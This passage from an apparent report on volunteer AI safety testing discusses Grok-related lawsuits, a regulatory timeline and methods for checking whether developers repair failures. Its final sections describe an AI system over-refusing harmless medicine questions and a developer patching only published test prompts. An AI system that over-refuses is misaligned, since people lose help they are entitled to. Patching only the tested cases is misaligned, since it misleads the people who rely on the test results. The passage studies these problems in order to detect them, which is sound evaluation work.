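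*Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the maximum penalties as $2,500 per wilful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. Oregon wants the court to count each misleading statement, omission or unfair tactic separately. A testing network that archives the exact wording and date of every safety claim could therefore help a state's lawyers even before it runs any tests.

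A high failure rate wouldn't decide such a case, because a court would have to consider what the company had led customers to expect and what it did once it knew of the abuse. SpaceX Super Intelligence, formerly xAI, says that "bad actors" misused the tool and that it acted promptly to tighten protections. Virginia's own investigators got inconsistent results shortly before the state filed its suit, which is unsurprising if they sent only a few requests. Several hundred scripted probes would show how often the safeguards failed.

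No court had ruled on either state's claims by early December, so it is unclear how much weight a judge would give to volunteers' tests. The company's lawyers would ask who had handled the transcripts and whether anyone could have altered them. The screen recordings and digital fingerprints that make a network credible to readers would help answer those questions.

### Legislators, buyers, insurers and the press

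Legislators can remove the limits that keep regulators from acting. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) says that getting a court to restrict a service is too slow for urgent cases, and suggests a new power for Ofcom to order temporary measures. A network's monthly results could show how long a serious failure usually lasts after someone first reports it, which would help legislators decide whether to grant this power.

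Large buyers can set safety terms in their contracts without a new law. A school district choosing a chatbot for 50,000 pupils could require an independent test, write a maximum failure rate into the contract, and withhold payment if the product exceeded it. The Kenyan parents had no such power over their schools. But organisations often buy a business version with different settings and filters, so results for the consumer app may not apply. The buyer should pay for a test of the version its pupils will use.

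Insurers can also use a failure rate, but to price coverage for a hospital's chatbot, they have to estimate how often a bad answer leads to a claim and how much the claim will cost. Volunteers can't measure either, though their results could help insurers decide which safeguards to require.

Journalists can't compel anyone to act, but their findings reach people who can. In January, Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group, cited press reports on Grok in a letter urging enforcement agencies to investigate. *Grok CSAM Enforcement Letter* (Winters, 2026) also links to a request for an investigation that a coalition of consumer groups made in August 2025, months before the public outcry. A network should expect to repeat its findings and keep the evidence ready for when officials take an interest.

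### Did outside tests change Grok?

Grok changed in early 2026. The North Carolina Department of Justice acknowledged that xAI's measures "appear to have reduced" the number of sexualised pictures. It is hard to tell which of the pressures on the company led to the change.

Outsiders had measured the problem before regulators stepped in. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* describes a study by the research group AI Forensics, based on 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok. It found that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire". The Independent gives the dates of several later steps:

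| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 December – 1 January | Users post the tweets that AI Forensics studied |
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens its investigation |
| Mid-January | X announces restrictions, and Reuters begins its tests |
| 16 January | California's attorney general orders X and Grok to stop generating explicit images without consent |
| 26 January | The European Commission announces its investigation |
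| 27–28 January | Reuters tests Grok again and gets a lower failure rate |
| 3 February | Reuters publishes its results |

Malaysia and Indonesia also temporarily blocked Grok in January. Outside pressure as a whole very likely led to the restrictions, since X announced them during an international scandal about exactly this behaviour. But the dates are not enough to separate the effect of the AI Forensics study from that of victims' complaints or the threat of fines. The lower rate in Reuters' second test is even harder to interpret, because it followed both the agency's request for comment and two official actions, and could have been chance.

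OpenAI updated GPT-5 before the Center for Countering Digital Hate published its report on the model, so publication cannot have caused the update. The BBC's second round of tests on AI assistants found fewer problems than the first, but it used different questions.

The clearest response to an outside finding came from X, over its age checks. Ofcom found that, under certain conditions, accounts not verified as belonging to adults could open age-restricted pornography. X fixed the problem as soon as Ofcom raised it. The problem was specific, and Ofcom can impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. X also benefited quickly, because Ofcom then set aside the part of its investigation that dealt with protecting children. This suggests that a precise finding works best when used by someone who can both punish a company and let it off. But the fix did not involve Grok's images, and that part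 of the case was still open in October, with no finding.

### Testing the repair

A developer that does respond might fix only how its model answers the prompts in the report, so repeating the same test could show a large improvement that users would hardly notice.

To find out, the network should send three sets of prompts after it publishes: the ones it disclosed, fresh ones on the same topics, and fresh ones on topics it has not yet reported on. Suppose all three would have had a failure rate of 10% before publication, and that each set has 200 prompts:

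| Disclosed prompts | Fresh prompts, same topics | Fresh prompts, other topics | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10% | The developer fixed only the published prompts |
| 1% | 2% | 10% | It fixed the behaviour on those topics |
| 1% | 2% | 2% | The product improved generally, perhaps with a new model |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | Nothing changed |

As with monthly rotation, all the prompts have to come from one pool. The disclosed set should also include prompts the chatbot handled well. If the network disclosed only failures, and each of those prompts fails half the time, about half would pass on the next attempt even if the developer had done nothing.

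A chatbot's failure rate can also fall because it refuses too many questions. If it stops answering any question that mentions medicines, it will no longer give dangerous doses, but it also won't help a parent read the label on a bottle of cough syrup. The network should add harmless questions on the same topics and check whether the chatbot refuses them more often than before.

None of this proves that publication caused a repair, because the developer may already have been working on it. The network could test whether publication leads to repairs by choosing at random which results to publish first. For example, it could announce the procedure, then draw five of ten topics for immediate publication and hold back results on the other five for three months. If publication had no effect, the chance that all five published topics would improve more than any of the others would be 1 in 252,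 because there are 252 ways to choose five topics from ten.

The draw would have to exclude failures too urgent to withhold. The comparison could also underestimate the influence of publication, because a developer embarrassed by the five published topics might improve on all ten, making the two groups look the same.
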